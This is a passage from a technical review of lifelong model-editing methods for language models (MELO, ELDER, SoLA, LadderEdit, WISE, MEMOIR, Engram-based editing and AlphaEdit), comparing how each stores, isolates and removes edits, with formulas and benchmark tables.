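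In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, Luo, Ran and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on the Supreme Court classification task from the GRACE experiments. They varied MELO's cluster radius, which changes how often the centres move, and counted the prompts for which MELO loaded a different block from the one assigned during editing. Runs with more centre updates had more of these mismatches and lower accuracy on both the edited and the unedited opinions.

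The moving centres may not explain all of this, because the radius also affects how many clusters form and how often their answers conflict. In tests by Yu and colleagues, a larger starting radius led to more conflicts and more forgotten edits. Luo and colleagues also blame repeated training of the adapters, but in MELO's published design each block learns from only one batch.

### ELDER shares its adapters

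Li and colleagues saw the hard boundaries between clusters as the main weakness of GRACE and MELO. Two wordings of the same question can fall on opposite sides of a boundary, so that they get entirely different adapters or one gets none. To avoid this, Li and colleagues gave up separate adapters in their editor, ELDER.

ELDER puts four rank-8 LoRA adapters in each of six layers and never adds more. In each layer, a small network called a router scores the four adapters based on the prompt's last token, and the scores sum to 1. The layer then uses the two highest-scoring adapters, weighted by their scores. Similar prompts get similar scores, so a slight rewording shifts the mixture a little instead of switching to a different adapter.

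ELDER identifies each edit by its combination of adapters. Each layer's four adapters form six possible pairs, so six layers allow 6⁶ = 46,656 combinations. Before training, ELDER assigns each edit a random combination, and edits with the same answer share one. An extra loss term trains the router to choose the assigned adapters. Without this term, generalization on zsRE fell from 90.2% to 87.2% in LLaMA2-7B.

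ELDER also uses the combinations to decide whether to apply any edit. It writes each one as a 24-digit binary code, with a 1 for every selected adapter, and compares a new prompt's code with those of all past edits. If the closest code differs in fewer than 12 places, ELDER turns on the adapters. This test is loose, because two random codes differ in 12 places on average, and a random code would almost always match at least one of 1,000 stored codes. The test can work only if the router assigns unrelated text codes that differ from every edit's code in at least 12 places. Apparently it did, since the average score on the eight general tasks was 31.1 after editing, compared with 31.2 before.

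Li and colleagues compared the editors after 1,000 edits. The table gives their results for LLaMA2-7B, with reliability first and generalization second.

| Editor | zsRE (%) | CounterFact (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T-Patcher | 62.9 / 48.4 | 88.9 / 77.8 |
| MELO | 64.6 / 42.9 | 51.4 / 35.7 |
| GRACE | 89.5 / 0.5 | 77.7 / 63.4 |
| ELDER | 94.0 / 90.2 | 95.1 / 90.8 |

ELDER generalized best on both datasets. It added 1.6 million parameters, compared with 4.1 million for GRACE, and ELDER's total stays the same regardless of the number of edits. MELO did much worse here than in its own paper, where it scored 0.98 on zsRE edits and 0.97 on held-out rewordings. Those results came from T5-small, a much smaller model, and MELO had learned several wordings of each question.

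ELDER cannot cleanly remove a single edit, only the entire collection. Each layer uses two of its four adapters for every edit, so an adapter contributes to half of all edits on average, and new edits keep retraining it. Deleting an edit's code does not help much, because the prompt may still match another code and switch on the same adapters.

### SoLA freezes the adapter and its key

SoLA, an editor by Luo and colleagues, takes the opposite approach by assigning a new LoRA adapter to each editing task, which is a group of one or more examples that the adapter learns together. It also stores a key for every example, again the activation of the prompt's last token. Once training on a task ends, SoLA freezes the adapter and its keys, so no later edit can retrain the adapter. SoLA also has no cluster centres that later edits could move.

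At inference, SoLA compares the prompt's activation with all stored keys and selects the nearest. If the distance is below 0.01, it adds the output of that key's adapter to the frozen layer's output. Otherwise it uses the original weights alone. Every key has the same threshold, which stays fixed as edits accumulate.

An adapter usually covers several layers, so the choice of whether to use it has to be the same in all of them. SoLA makes this choice once, at the first edited layer, and applies it to the remaining edited layers. The comparison therefore uses activations that no adapter has changed yet. In BERT, for example, the adapters are in layers 9 to 11, and SoLA makes the choice at layer 9. MELO looks up its keys in a separate earlier layer, layer 4 in BERT.

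This design nearly isolates edits. A new key can affect an old edit only if it lies closer to one of the old edit's prompts than the old key does, and the threshold is so small that the two keys would have to be almost identical. This can happen when the same fact changes twice. Two edits with the same prompt have the same key, so the nearest-key rule cannot choose between them and an operator would have to delete the older edit.

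The smallest unit SoLA can remove is a task. Deleting a task's keys permanently switches off its adapter, which Luo and colleagues tried on a few zsRE questions. This removes a single edit if the task contains only one fact and its rewordings. When a task contains several facts, they share an adapter, as the edits in a MELO batch share a block. Deleting one key then stops SoLA from matching that prompt, but the adapter still contains what it learned from the prompt.

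### SoLA's results beside MELO, ELDER and GRACE

Luo and colleagues used the three tasks from the GRACE paper. Their results table seems to have two column headings swapped, because its GRACE scores match those of Hartvigsen and colleagues only when the headings are switched. The table below uses the corrected order. Each cell gives the score on the original task, then the score on past edits. Lower perplexity is better.

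| Editor | Court opinions (accuracy) | zsRE (F1) | Biographies (perplexity) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 0.81 / 0.82 | 0.69 / 0.96 | 15.84 / 7.14 |
| ELDER | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.72 / 0.97 | 16.12 / 5.87 |
| MELO | 0.96 / 0.92 | 0.72 / 0.98 | 17.45 / 1.04 |
| SoLA | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.99 | 15.15 / 1.01 |

The benefit of an adapter is clearest on the biographies. MELO and SoLA both reach a perplexity near 1, which means that the model predicts almost every word of the corrected sentence with near certainty. GRACE, which has to steer a whole sentence with one vector at the end of the prompt, has a perplexity of 7.14.

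SoLA's lead over MELO is much less certain. The GRACE and MELO scores are identical to those in the MELO paper, so Luo and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the editors again. The starting models may also have differed. With its adapters off, SoLA should score the same as the unedited model. But its scores on the original task are slightly better than those Hartvigsen and colleagues reported before editing: 0.73 against 0.72 on questions, and 15.15 against 15.98 on web text, where lower is better. A difference of 0.01 on zsRE therefore means little. The gain of 0.03 on edited court opinions is larger but depends on the same comparison.

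Sentences that were already accurate give better evidence that SoLA's edits stay within their scope. Their perplexity was 8.7 before editing, and SoLA changed it much less (to 7.35) than MELO did (to 2.66). Nobody had edited these sentences, so MELO's adapters must have been acting on prompts outside their scope, even though the lower perplexity looks like an improvement.

The results give little evidence of how well the method handles rewordings, because Luo and colleagues do not report a separate generalization score. In their plot of T5-small's activations, five questions and their rewordings form visible groups, but the rewordings would also have to fall within 0.01 of a stored key. They do not say which distance measure they use, so it is hard to tell how strict this threshold is.

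The adapter's rank also has to be chosen carefully. On the court opinions, accuracy on past edits rose from 0.84 at rank 1 to 0.95 at rank 4, then dropped to 0.71 at rank 10. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The choice of layers mattered too, with a score of 0.61 for adapters in BERT's first three layers and 0.95 for adapters in its last three.

SoLA reports using only 0.08 million parameters, but this counts only the parameters being trained at one time. Every finished adapter still has to be stored. At rank 4, adapting BERT's last three layers takes 3 × 4 × (3,072 + 768) = 46,080 parameters per task. A thousand tasks would need about 46 million, more than 40% of the size of BERT.

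### Shrinking each adapter after training

In larger models, storage becomes the main obstacle to giving every edit its own adapter. LadderEdit, by Yu and colleagues (not the group behind MELO), reduces the storage needed by compressing each adapter separately. Its tests supply the right adapter for every prompt, so errors in the scope decision don't affect the measured effect of compression.

LadderEdit first trains an ordinary rank-8 adapter for the edit, which the paper calls the exact adapter. In LLaMA-3-8B, this has 5.05 million parameters. It then applies singular value decomposition to each adapted layer's update, which rewrites the update as a sum of eight rank-one terms ordered by size:

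Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₈u₈v₈ᵀ

The numbers σ₁ to σ₈ are the singular values, and each u and v is a vector of length 1. Keeping only the first r terms gives the closest rank-r approximation. At rank 1, the adapter takes an eighth of the space and keeps about 55% of the update's energy (the sum of its squared entries).

LadderEdit proposes a rank for each edit instead of relying on 55% being enough. It bases the proposal on how much of the update truncation would discard and the margin by which the exact adapter passed its tests. It then checks the shortened adapter on a few probe prompts for reliability, generalization and locality. If the adapter fails, LadderEdit restores one more term and tests again, up to the full rank of 8. Starting from the proposed rank reduces testing to an average of 1.21 rounds per edit, compared with the eight needed to try every rank.

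Most edits need only rank 1. In streams of 2,000 edits, 81.2% passed at rank 1 on zsRE and 76.4% on CounterFact. In a separate count of 1,000 zsRE edits, LadderEdit stored 79.4% at rank 1 and another 16.1% at rank 2.

Truncating an adapter can remove a term that the edit needs. One zsRE edit recorded that the footballer Stanislav Romanov had played for Spartak Myjava. At rank 1, the model answered "FC Spartak Mytishchi", which has the right form but names the wrong club, and rank 2 restored the correct answer. But for 4.3% of zsRE edits and 6.7% of CounterFact edits, the rank-1 adapter passed tests that the exact adapter failed, possibly because the discarded terms fitted the edit's wording too closely.

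For 10,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B, total storage fell from 100.93 GB to 19.44 GB, or from about 10.1 MB to 1.9 MB per edit. The model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per parameter, so even the compressed edits need more space than the model.

Storage still grows with every edit, because each one keeps at least a rank-1 adapter. Yu and colleagues report that the saving rises from a factor of 2 at 100 edits to almost 12 at 50,000. Truncating from rank 8 to rank 1 saves at most a factor of 8, so the larger figure must also reflect some other change in the storage or in how they counted it.

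Discarding some adapters works much worse. In a test with 512 zsRE edits, keeping 91 exact adapters and dropping the rest gave an overall score of 0.420. Storing every edit at rank 1 used less memory and scored 0.765. LadderEdit scored 0.866 with about the same memory as the 91 exact adapters.

An adapter can pass the probe tests and still behave differently from the exact one on other prompts. LadderEdit uses only two probes per edit on zsRE and three on CounterFact, and results on these probes correlated only moderately with results on held-out prompts (r = 0.62).

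LadderEdit can remove edits individually, because each has its own adapter, which is normally compressed independently of the others. But when the stored adapters exceed a memory limit, LadderEdit lowers the rank of those whose extra terms add the least for the space they take. A new edit can therefore degrade an old one, and deleting the new edit later does not restore the discarded terms. To restore them, an operator would need a copy of the exact adapter, and keeping that copy would use the storage that compression was meant to save.

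## From 2024: side memories shared by groups of edits (WISE and its successors)

A side memory stores all the edits in one extra copy of a single weight matrix, so its size stays fixed, while separate adapters take up more storage with every edit. The model uses the copy only for prompts that seem to concern an edit. *WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this design. It protects the original model well but does less to protect the edits from each other, because hundreds of them share the same weights.

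### Switching between a matrix and its copy

WISE copies the second matrix of one feed-forward layer, the kind of matrix that ROME edits. In LLaMA-2-7B, Wang and colleagues chose the 28th of 32 layers. The first two layers and the last worked badly in their tests.

Call the original matrix W, the copy W′, and the activation vector that enters them a. For each prompt, WISE computes a score:

s = ‖(W′ − W)a‖

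The score measures how much the copy would change the layer's output. At first the two matrices are identical, so every score is zero. As training changes W′, the score rises for prompts whose activations resemble those of edited prompts. The layer uses W′ if the score exceeds a threshold ε, and W otherwise.

This works only if edited and unrelated prompts get clearly different scores. WISE therefore adds a margin loss to the usual training loss for the new answer. With s_e as the score of an edited prompt and s_u as the score of an unrelated one, the margin loss is

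max(0, s_u − α) + max(0, β − s_e) + max(0, γ − (s_e − s_u))

Wang and colleagues set α to 5, β to 20 and γ to 10. The first term pushes the scores of unrelated prompts below 5, and the second pushes the scores of edited prompts above 20. The third pushes the gap between them to at least 10, which is already the case once the first two terms reach zero. WISE then sets ε to the lowest score that any edited prompt has had so far.

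The margin loss makes the edits somewhat less reliable. After 1,000 zsRE edits to LLaMA-2-7B, WISE scored 0.77 for reliability and 1.00 for locality. Without the margin loss, it scored 0.84 and 0.72.

WISE cannot attribute an answer to a single edit, because the score combines the effects of everything in the copy. Edits are also not isolated, because they share a threshold. If every edited prompt so far scores at least 20 and a difficult new edit reaches only 8, the threshold drops to 8 for all prompts, and an unrelated prompt with a score of 9 now goes through the copy. An older edit can also stop applying, because later training changes W′ and may push its prompt's score below the saved threshold.

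### Shards and overlapping masks

If only a few edits have the whole matrix to themselves, they tend to overfit. If many edits share the same weights, they overwrite each other. To balance the two, WISE divides the edits into k groups called shards. Each shard gets its own copy of the side memory and a random mask, which marks a fraction ρ of the weights with a 1 and the rest with a 0. Training on shard i changes only the weights marked 1:

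W′ᵢ ← W′ᵢ − η(Mᵢ ⊙ gᵢ)

Here Mᵢ is the mask, gᵢ is the gradient, η is the learning rate, and ⊙ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry.

Because WISE draws the masks independently, a given weight is in both of two masks with probability ρ². Wang and colleagues used two shards and ρ = 0.2, so the masks share 4% of the matrix. In LLaMA-2-7B, the matrix has about 45.1 million weights (4,096 × 11,008). Each shard can change 9.0 million of them, and a fifth of those, 1.8 million, are also open to the other shard. Edits within a shard are not separated, so if 1,000 edits are split evenly, each shard's 500 edits train the same 9.0 million weights.

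WISE then combines the shards into one side memory with Ties-Merge, an existing technique for merging models. Ties-Merge first discards the smallest weight changes. For each remaining weight, it picks the sign with the larger total change and averages only the changes with that sign. For example, if one shard raised a weight by 0.3 and the other lowered it by 0.1, the merged change is 0.3 and the second shard's change is discarded. If both shards had raised the weight, by 0.3 and 0.1, the merged change would be their average, 0.2.

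In a test with two shards of 50 edits, reliability was 0.85 with Ties-Merge and 0.63 with plain averaging. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to conflicting changes in the overlap. Plain averaging also halves every change that only one shard made, which may explain much of the loss.

Masks that share no weights would avoid these conflicts, but they performed worse. With five shards and ρ = 0.2, overlapping masks scored 0.73 for reliability and 0.68 for generalization after 1,000 edits, compared with 0.64 and 0.61 for disjoint masks. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared weights act as anchors that help the shards fit together.

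### What an operator can remove from WISE

Before merging, an operator could discard one shard's copy and keep the other, which would remove about 500 edits at once in the 1,000-edit run. The operator could not remove just one of those edits, because training for each edit started from weights that previous edits had already changed.

Merging removes even the boundary between shards. If changes of 0.3 and 0.1 are merged into 0.2, the original values can't be recovered from the result. A shard can be removed by merging the others again, but only if every shard has been stored separately. In longer runs, WISE merges repeatedly into the same side memory, so a later shard may also depend on earlier ones.

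A second version, WISE-Retrieve, keeps several side memories instead of merging everything into one. It computes the score for each memory and uses the one with the highest score if that score is above the threshold. An operator can delete one memory without changing the others, but each memory holds a large group of edits. In the published pseudocode, WISE merges the shards within a memory before starting the next memory.

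WISE-Retrieve also has to find the right memory, and after 3,000 zsRE edits it did so for only about 60% of edited prompts. Its average over reliability, generalization and locality was 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the merged version and 0.82 for a version that was always given the right memory. Wang and colleagues think similar questions produce high scores in several memories. If one memory were deleted, some of its prompts could therefore go to another memory and get an answer meant for a different question.

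Training each new memory to stay inactive on a sample of earlier edits improved retrieval, raising the share of correct choices to nearly 88%. But each new memory then depends on the edits in older ones, so edits can no longer be removed exactly.

*REPAIR* (2025), which *HoReN* describes as a closed-loop extension of WISE, checks edits on new samples and prunes an update from the side memory when its error rate is too high. A successful edit would not trigger this pruning, even if someone wanted to withdraw it.

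### The claim that earlier editors face a three-way trade-off

Wang and colleagues argue that earlier editors could not combine reliability, generalization and locality over a long stream of edits. They call this an "impossible triangle" and present WISE as a solution. Editors that change the original weights damage unrelated knowledge, while editors that retrieve stored activations fail on rewordings. The paper's evidence is a comparison on zsRE, and the table gives the results for LLaMA-2-7B after 1,000 edits. FT-EWC is fine-tuning with a penalty on changing weights that mattered for past edits.

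| Editor | Reliability | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| FT-EWC | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| MEMIT, all edits in one batch | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 0.93 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.77 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

WISE has the best balance of the editors in the table, but calling the trade-off "impossible" to avoid is too strong, because the table only compares existing editors. WISE does not avoid the trade-off completely, since its reliability fell from 0.98 after one edit to 0.77 after 1,000. FT-EWC is nearly as good on the first two measures, so the main gain from WISE is locality, which comes from keeping the original matrix and switching back to it.

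GRACE generalizes poorly because repeated splits shrink its radii so fast that rewordings fall outside them. Wang and colleagues saw this when they followed its codebook through 15 edits, even with a starting radius of 500. They also suspect that the last token's activation represents meaning poorly in models like LLaMA, which would explain why GRACE did better in T5's encoder.

Two features of the test probably make WISE look better than it is. First, the locality prompts are unrelated search queries, and an edit is less likely to change the answers to these than to CounterFact's neighborhood prompts. Second, the test seems to have given the model the correct earlier tokens as it produced each answer, a practice that Yang and colleagues criticized in *The Mirage of Model Editing*. This would explain why, in one of the listed failures, the edited model started wrong but ended correctly, answering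 "Leez Shipbuilding" instead of "Lockheed Shipbuilding".

### MEMOIR gives each prompt its own mask

WISE's masks are random, so any two shards overlap by about the same amount, whatever facts they hold. *MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) instead derives a mask from each prompt, so that similar prompts share more weights than unrelated ones.

MEMOIR adds a second matrix, W_m, beside the original feed-forward matrix W₀. It starts at zero and holds all the edits. For an activation vector a, the layer's output is

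W₀a + W_m(M(a) ⊙ a)

The mask M(a) keeps some entries of a and sets the rest to zero. Each entry multiplies one column of W_m, so training on an edit changes only the columns that its mask selects. In LLaMA-3-8B, the mask selects 4,096 of 14,336 columns.

A procedure called TopHash chooses the columns. It averages the activations over the prompt's tokens, subtracts an average computed from 100 unrelated prompts, and finds the 4,096 largest entries. A fixed shuffle then assigns those entries to other columns. Rewordings of a prompt have similar activations, so they get similar masks. The shuffle moves the edits away from the columns with the strongest inputs, where new changes would be most likely to damage old ones.

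Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues tested both steps with 1,000 zsRE edits. Without the shuffle, reliability fell from 0.94 to 0.87. They also assigned each exact prompt a fixed random mask, regardless of its similarity to other prompts. Reliability was 0.95, but generalization fell from 0.85 to 0.31 because a reworded prompt got an unrelated mask. Giving similar prompts similar masks helps edits carry over to rewordings, but it also lets similar facts interfere, as with ROME's overlapping keys.

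Even unrelated prompts share many columns. If masks were random, two would share about 4,096²/14,336 ≈ 1,170 columns, or 29% of each mask. After 1,000 edits, the average column is in 286 of the masks. The paper describes the subsets as distinct, but it is unlikely that any edit uses a column that no other edit uses. Smaller masks would overlap less, but accuracy and generalization fell when the masks became too small.

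MEMOIR stores the mask of every edited prompt. When a new prompt arrives, it finds the stored mask that overlaps most with the new prompt's mask. If the two masks share at least 40% of their columns, MEMOIR applies the stored mask to W_m. Otherwise, it uses W₀ alone. When MEMOIR skipped this lookup and used each prompt's own mask, generalization dropped to 0.77 and locality to 0.68.

The lookup gives MEMOIR better attribution than WISE because it identifies one matching edit for each prompt, but the output still includes contributions from every other edit that changed the same columns. An operator can delete an edit's stored mask, but the edit's weight changes remain in W_m and continue to affect edits that share its columns. The deleted edit's prompt may also match a similar edit, which would switch many of those columns back on.

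MEMOIR keeps old edits working for longer. After 1,000 edits, accuracy on the first 100 was still close to 0.90. The table compares editors on LLaMA-3-8B with zsRE, and each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality.

| Editor | 1,000 edits | 15,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 1.00 / 0.37 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.28 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.66 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.43 / 0.41 / 1.00 |
| MEMOIR | 0.94 / 0.85 / 1.00 | 0.87 / 0.78 / 0.98 |

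The researchers trained WISE on this model for 30 steps per edit instead of the 70 they used on LLaMA-2-7B, which may have lowered WISE's scores. But MEMOIR also led on LLaMA-2-7B, where they used WISE's published results. MEMOIR scored 0.97, 0.90 and 1.00 there after 1,000 edits, so the three measures are not as incompatible as the "impossible triangle" suggests.

A model edited with MEMOIR can rarely reason from the edited facts. After 100 edits, it recalled 98% of them but scored 0.20 on a benchmark of their logical consequences.

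### Memory tables built into the model

WISE and MEMOIR add a memory to a finished model, but some 2026 models already contain one that an editor can address directly. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces DeepSeek's Engram architecture, which stores vectors for n-grams (short sequences of consecutive tokens). Its designers call this conditional memory because each input uses only the vectors for the n-grams it contains.

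At every position in the text, the model takes the last two tokens, the last three tokens, and so on. Several hash functions turn each sequence into row numbers in large tables. The model retrieves those rows and multiplies the result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the context. It then adds the product to its internal state for that position. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes one configuration that does this at layers 2 and 15 of 36.

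The tables can be very large because the model reads only a few rows at a time. In Engram-40B, they hold 18.5 billion of the model's 39.5 billion parameters. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the system can fetch rows in advance from cheaper memory. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next use related designs.

The lookup also makes local edits possible. A GRACE key matches any prompt with a nearby activation, but an Engram row is read only when its n-gram appears or, occasionally, when another n-gram hashes to the same row. *User as Engram* (Li, 2026) used this to store facts about individual users, changing about 16 rows per fact. Li compared these edits with training a LoRA adapter for each of 20 users on the same small model. The adapters more than tripled the model's loss on unrelated text, while the row edits left it unchanged to four decimal places.

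Li could combine different users' edits without interference because they used different rows. Facts about the same user interfered with each other because the model often read their rows together. When a user had more than about 30 facts, Li optimized all of that user's rows jointly.

### EngramEdit solves for shared embeddings together

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to general knowledge editing. The main obstacle is that the table's addresses belong to n-grams, while edits concern facts. For example, the prompts "the employer of Alex" and "the mother tongue of Alex" both use the embedding for "of Alex", so changing it to edit one fact also affects the other. If two prompts have exactly the same n-grams at the end of the subject, the memory has to change in the same way for both, even if the edits need different changes.

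EngramEdit handles a batch of edits in three steps. First, the model writes four rewordings of each prompt, because different wordings use different n-grams. Next, gradient descent finds a change to the memory's output at the subject's last token that makes the new answer likely in all the wordings. Finally, EngramEdit adjusts the embeddings for sequences of two, three and four tokens to produce these changes.

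The last step is a least-squares problem. Matrix A has a row for every wording and a column for every n-gram, with a 1 where the wording uses the n-gram. B contains the required changes, and U contains the unknown embedding updates. The solution is

U = (AᵀA + Λ)⁻¹AᵀB

Λ is a diagonal matrix of penalties. They are higher for short or common n-grams, which unrelated text is more likely to use.

A small example shows why individual edits are hard to remove from the result. Suppose the memory has to change by 10 for the first edit and by 5 for the second. Each edit uses the shared embedding for "of Alex" and one embedding of its own. With small, equal penalties, the solution changes the shared embedding by 5, the first edit's own embedding by 5 and the second edit's by 0. The table shows the effects of different ways of removing the first edit.

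| Embedding updates kept | Change for first edit | Change for second edit |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 | 5 |
| All except those the first edit uses | 0 | 0 |
| All except the first edit's own | 5 | 5 |
| New solution for the second edit alone | 2.5 | 5 |

Deleting everything the first edit uses also destroys the second edit, while deleting only the first edit's own embedding leaves half of the first edit in place. Neither removal is exact, because neither gives the result in the last row. Higher penalties on shared embeddings reduce the problem. If the penalty on "of Alex" were eight times as high, the second edit's own embedding would change by 3.5, and that change would remain if everything the first edit uses were deleted.

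Cai and colleagues prove that when edits share no n-grams, the joint problem splits into independent parts with the same solution. An operator can therefore delete one such edit without changing the solution for the rest of its batch. Edits in later batches may still depend on it, because EngramEdit calculates their targets on the model that earlier batches have changed.

### EngramEdit's results and the cost of sharing

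Cai and colleagues tested EngramEdit on LongCat-Flash-Lite, a model with 68.5 billion parameters, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram embeddings. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality in percent. On zsRE, locality here means the accuracy of answers to unrelated questions. MoEEdit changes the model's feed-forward weights, while direct fine-tuning trains the same kind of n-gram embeddings as EngramEdit.

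| Method | CounterFact | zsRE |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 9.5 / 11.2 / 86.8 | 36.9 / 36.5 / 41.6 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 / 67.1 / 63.5 | 85.1 / 78.7 / 44.4 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 99.0 / 59.1 / 85.2 | 66.9 / 56.5 / 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 / 97.0 / 85.2 | 97.3 / 93.7 / 38.3 |

Much of EngramEdit's lead in generalization on CounterFact comes from the rewordings, since direct fine-tuning's generalization rose to 90.7% when it used the same ones. Solving for all the wordings jointly also matters, since EngramEdit's generalization on CounterFact fell to 72.8% and its reliability on zsRE to 57.4% when Cai and colleagues solved for each wording independently.

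The edits also helped with questions that combine several facts when the model wrote out its reasoning. With written reasoning, the model using EngramEdit answered 36.9% of two-step questions correctly, compared with 12.6% for the next best method, fine-tuning the feed-forward weights. Without it, the model using EngramEdit answered 9.5% correctly. Written steps name the intermediate facts, and the n-grams in those steps can activate the edited embeddings.

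The edited answers depend closely on these embeddings. After the 2,000 CounterFact edits, Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for one fact at a time, 4.7 embeddings per fact on average. Of the 5,850 prompts that had favoured the new answer, 5,228 stopped doing so. When they switched off the same number of other updates instead, all 5,850 still favoured it. An operator can therefore find the updates behind most edits, but switching off a shared embedding also removes the changes it carries for other edits.

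After 5,000 CounterFact edits, only 285 of the 22,778 updated n-grams were shared by more than one fact. These involved 433 facts, which accounted for 48 of the 49 failed edits. Edits with shared n-grams thus succeeded about 89% of the time, compared with 99.98% for the rest. Sharing would probably be more common in a stream with many corrections about the same people or companies.

Updates can also affect facts that nobody edited. After 2,000 edits, the model gave wrong answers to 3.2% of the neighborhood prompts it had originally answered correctly. In about 80% of these cases, the prompt had activated only embeddings belonging to other edits.

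LongCat-Flash-Lite adds its n-gram embeddings together without a gate, which keeps the least-squares problem linear. Cai and colleagues also derive a version for gated memories like those in the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but they tested only the ungated one.

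## From late 2024: weight updates projected away from preserved knowledge (AlphaEdit)

WISE and MEMOIR protect the original model by leaving its weights unchanged. AlphaEdit, like ROME and MEMIT, writes every edit into those weights. The edited model runs at its usual speed because it doesn't have to search a table or decide which inputs an edit applies to. To protect existing knowledge, AlphaEdit confines each weight change to directions that a sample of that knowledge does not use. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a change leaves the layer's output for the sampled knowledge exactly the same. In practice the protection is only approximate, and it does not keep the edits separate from each other.

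### What the null space is

The null space of a set of keys contains every direction at right angles to all of them. For example, if a layer has three-dimensional keys, and (10, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0) represent knowledge to preserve, the null space of these two keys is the third axis, because both have a zero in third place. If every row of a weight change is a multiple of (0, 0, 1), the change adds nothing to the output for either key, however large it is. The same is true for any combination of the two keys, such as (3, −7, 0).

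A projector is a matrix, P, that keeps the part of a vector lying in the null space and removes the rest. Here, P sets the first two entries to zero. If the Space Needle's key is k₁ = (6, 0, 8), then Pk₁ = (0, 0, 8), and an edit can use only this part of the key. To change the layer's output at k₁ by r, the update has to be r(0, 0, 0.125), since 0.125 × 8 = 1.

This update has to be larger when less of the key lies in the null space. If the key's third entry were 1 instead of 8, the update would have to be eight times as large, and if it were 0, no permitted change could affect the output. The model already knows about the Space Needle, so AlphaEdit can edit it only because the preserved sample doesn't cover all of its key.

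### How AlphaEdit computes an update

AlphaEdit takes its sample of existing knowledge from Wikipedia, as MEMIT does. It runs 100,000 facts through the model and collects their keys as the columns of a matrix, K₀. In LLaMA-3-8B each key has 14,336 entries, so K₀ is 14,336 × 100,000. To avoid working with so many columns, AlphaEdit uses K₀K₀ᵀ, which is only 14,336 × 14,336 and has the same left null space. If xᵀK₀K₀ᵀ is zero, then so is xᵀK₀K₀ᵀx, the squared length of xᵀK₀, so x is at right angles to every preserved key.

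The next step is an eigendecomposition:

K₀K₀ᵀ = UΛUᵀ

Each column of U is a direction, and the matching eigenvalue in Λ is the sum of that direction's squared dot products with the preserved keys. If the eigenvalue is zero, no preserved key has a component along that direction. AlphaEdit gathers the directions with zero eigenvalues into a matrix Û and forms the projector P = ÛÛᵀ. Any update of the form ΔP then satisfies (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀.

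For a batch of edits with keys K₁ and target values V₁, AlphaEdit looks for the Δ that minimizes

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The first term measures how far the new edits are from their targets. The second keeps the update small, which also ensures a stable solution. The third discourages changes to the outputs for Kₚ, the keys of all earlier edits. Fang and colleagues assume those edits reached their targets exactly, so protecting them means leaving their outputs unchanged. MEMIT's term for preserved knowledge is missing because the projection is supposed to make it zero.

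Let R = V₁ − WK₁ be the residual. Setting the derivative to zero and using the fact that projecting twice is the same as projecting once (P² = P) gives

ΔP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I) = RK₁ᵀP

The update to add to W is therefore

RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

For comparison, MEMIT's update for a stream of edits is

RK₁ᵀ(KₚKₚᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + K₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT penalizes changes along heavily used directions, while AlphaEdit blocks them and treats all the remaining directions equally. P depends only on K₀, so AlphaEdit computes it once for each edited layer and reuses it for every batch. Fang and colleagues describe the difference from MEMIT as a single line of code.

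### Edits still mix inside the null space

P is constructed without reference to the edits, so it separates them from preserved knowledge but not necessarily from each other. Suppose a second landmark in the example has the key k₂ = (0, 6, 8). Its cosine with the Space Needle's key is 0.64, so the two keys are similar but distinct. P removes their entries in the protected directions, which are the only entries that differ, so both keys become (0, 0, 8).

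The table applies AlphaEdit's formula to one output coordinate. The first edit needs a change of 10 at k₁, and the second needs a change of 5 at k₂.

| Updates in the layer | Change at the preserved keys | Change at k₁ | Change at k₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First edit only | 0 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Both edits, in order | 0 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Both, then the first subtracted | 0 | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Second edit only | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

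The preserved keys remain protected, but the two edits end up roughly halfway between their targets. The term for earlier edits cannot prevent this, because it protects the first edit only by shrinking the second update, which leaves the second edit incomplete. Subtracting the first update later does not give the result of the second edit alone, so exact removal fails here as it does for ROME.

A one-dimensional null space is an extreme case. Real layers leave many more directions free, and few pairs of keys would coincide completely. Even so, projection can increase or reduce the overlap between two edits, and the output still combines contributions from all edits. AlphaEdit therefore does not isolate edits or provide a way to attribute an answer to one of them.

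### Results after 2,000 edits

Fang and colleagues made 2,000 edits to three models in batches of 100. In the 2026 reproducibility study, Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment with the released code and got almost the same scores. The table gives reliability, generalization and locality for LLaMA-3-8B as percentages. On zsRE, locality again means accuracy on unrelated questions.

| | CounterFact | zsRE |
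|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.9 / 10.6 / 89.5 | 37.0 / 36.3 / 31.9 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 / 64.7 / 51.6 | 34.6 / 31.3 / 18.5 |
| AlphaEdit, original | 98.9 / 94.2 / 67.9 | 94.5 / 91.1 / 32.6 |
| AlphaEdit, reproduced | 99.3 / 93.4 / 69.0 | 94.5 / 90.7 / 32.9 |

How much the projection helps depends on the model. On GPT-J, AlphaEdit improved CounterFact reliability only slightly over MEMIT, from 98.6% to 99.8%, but raised locality from 63.6% to 75.5%.

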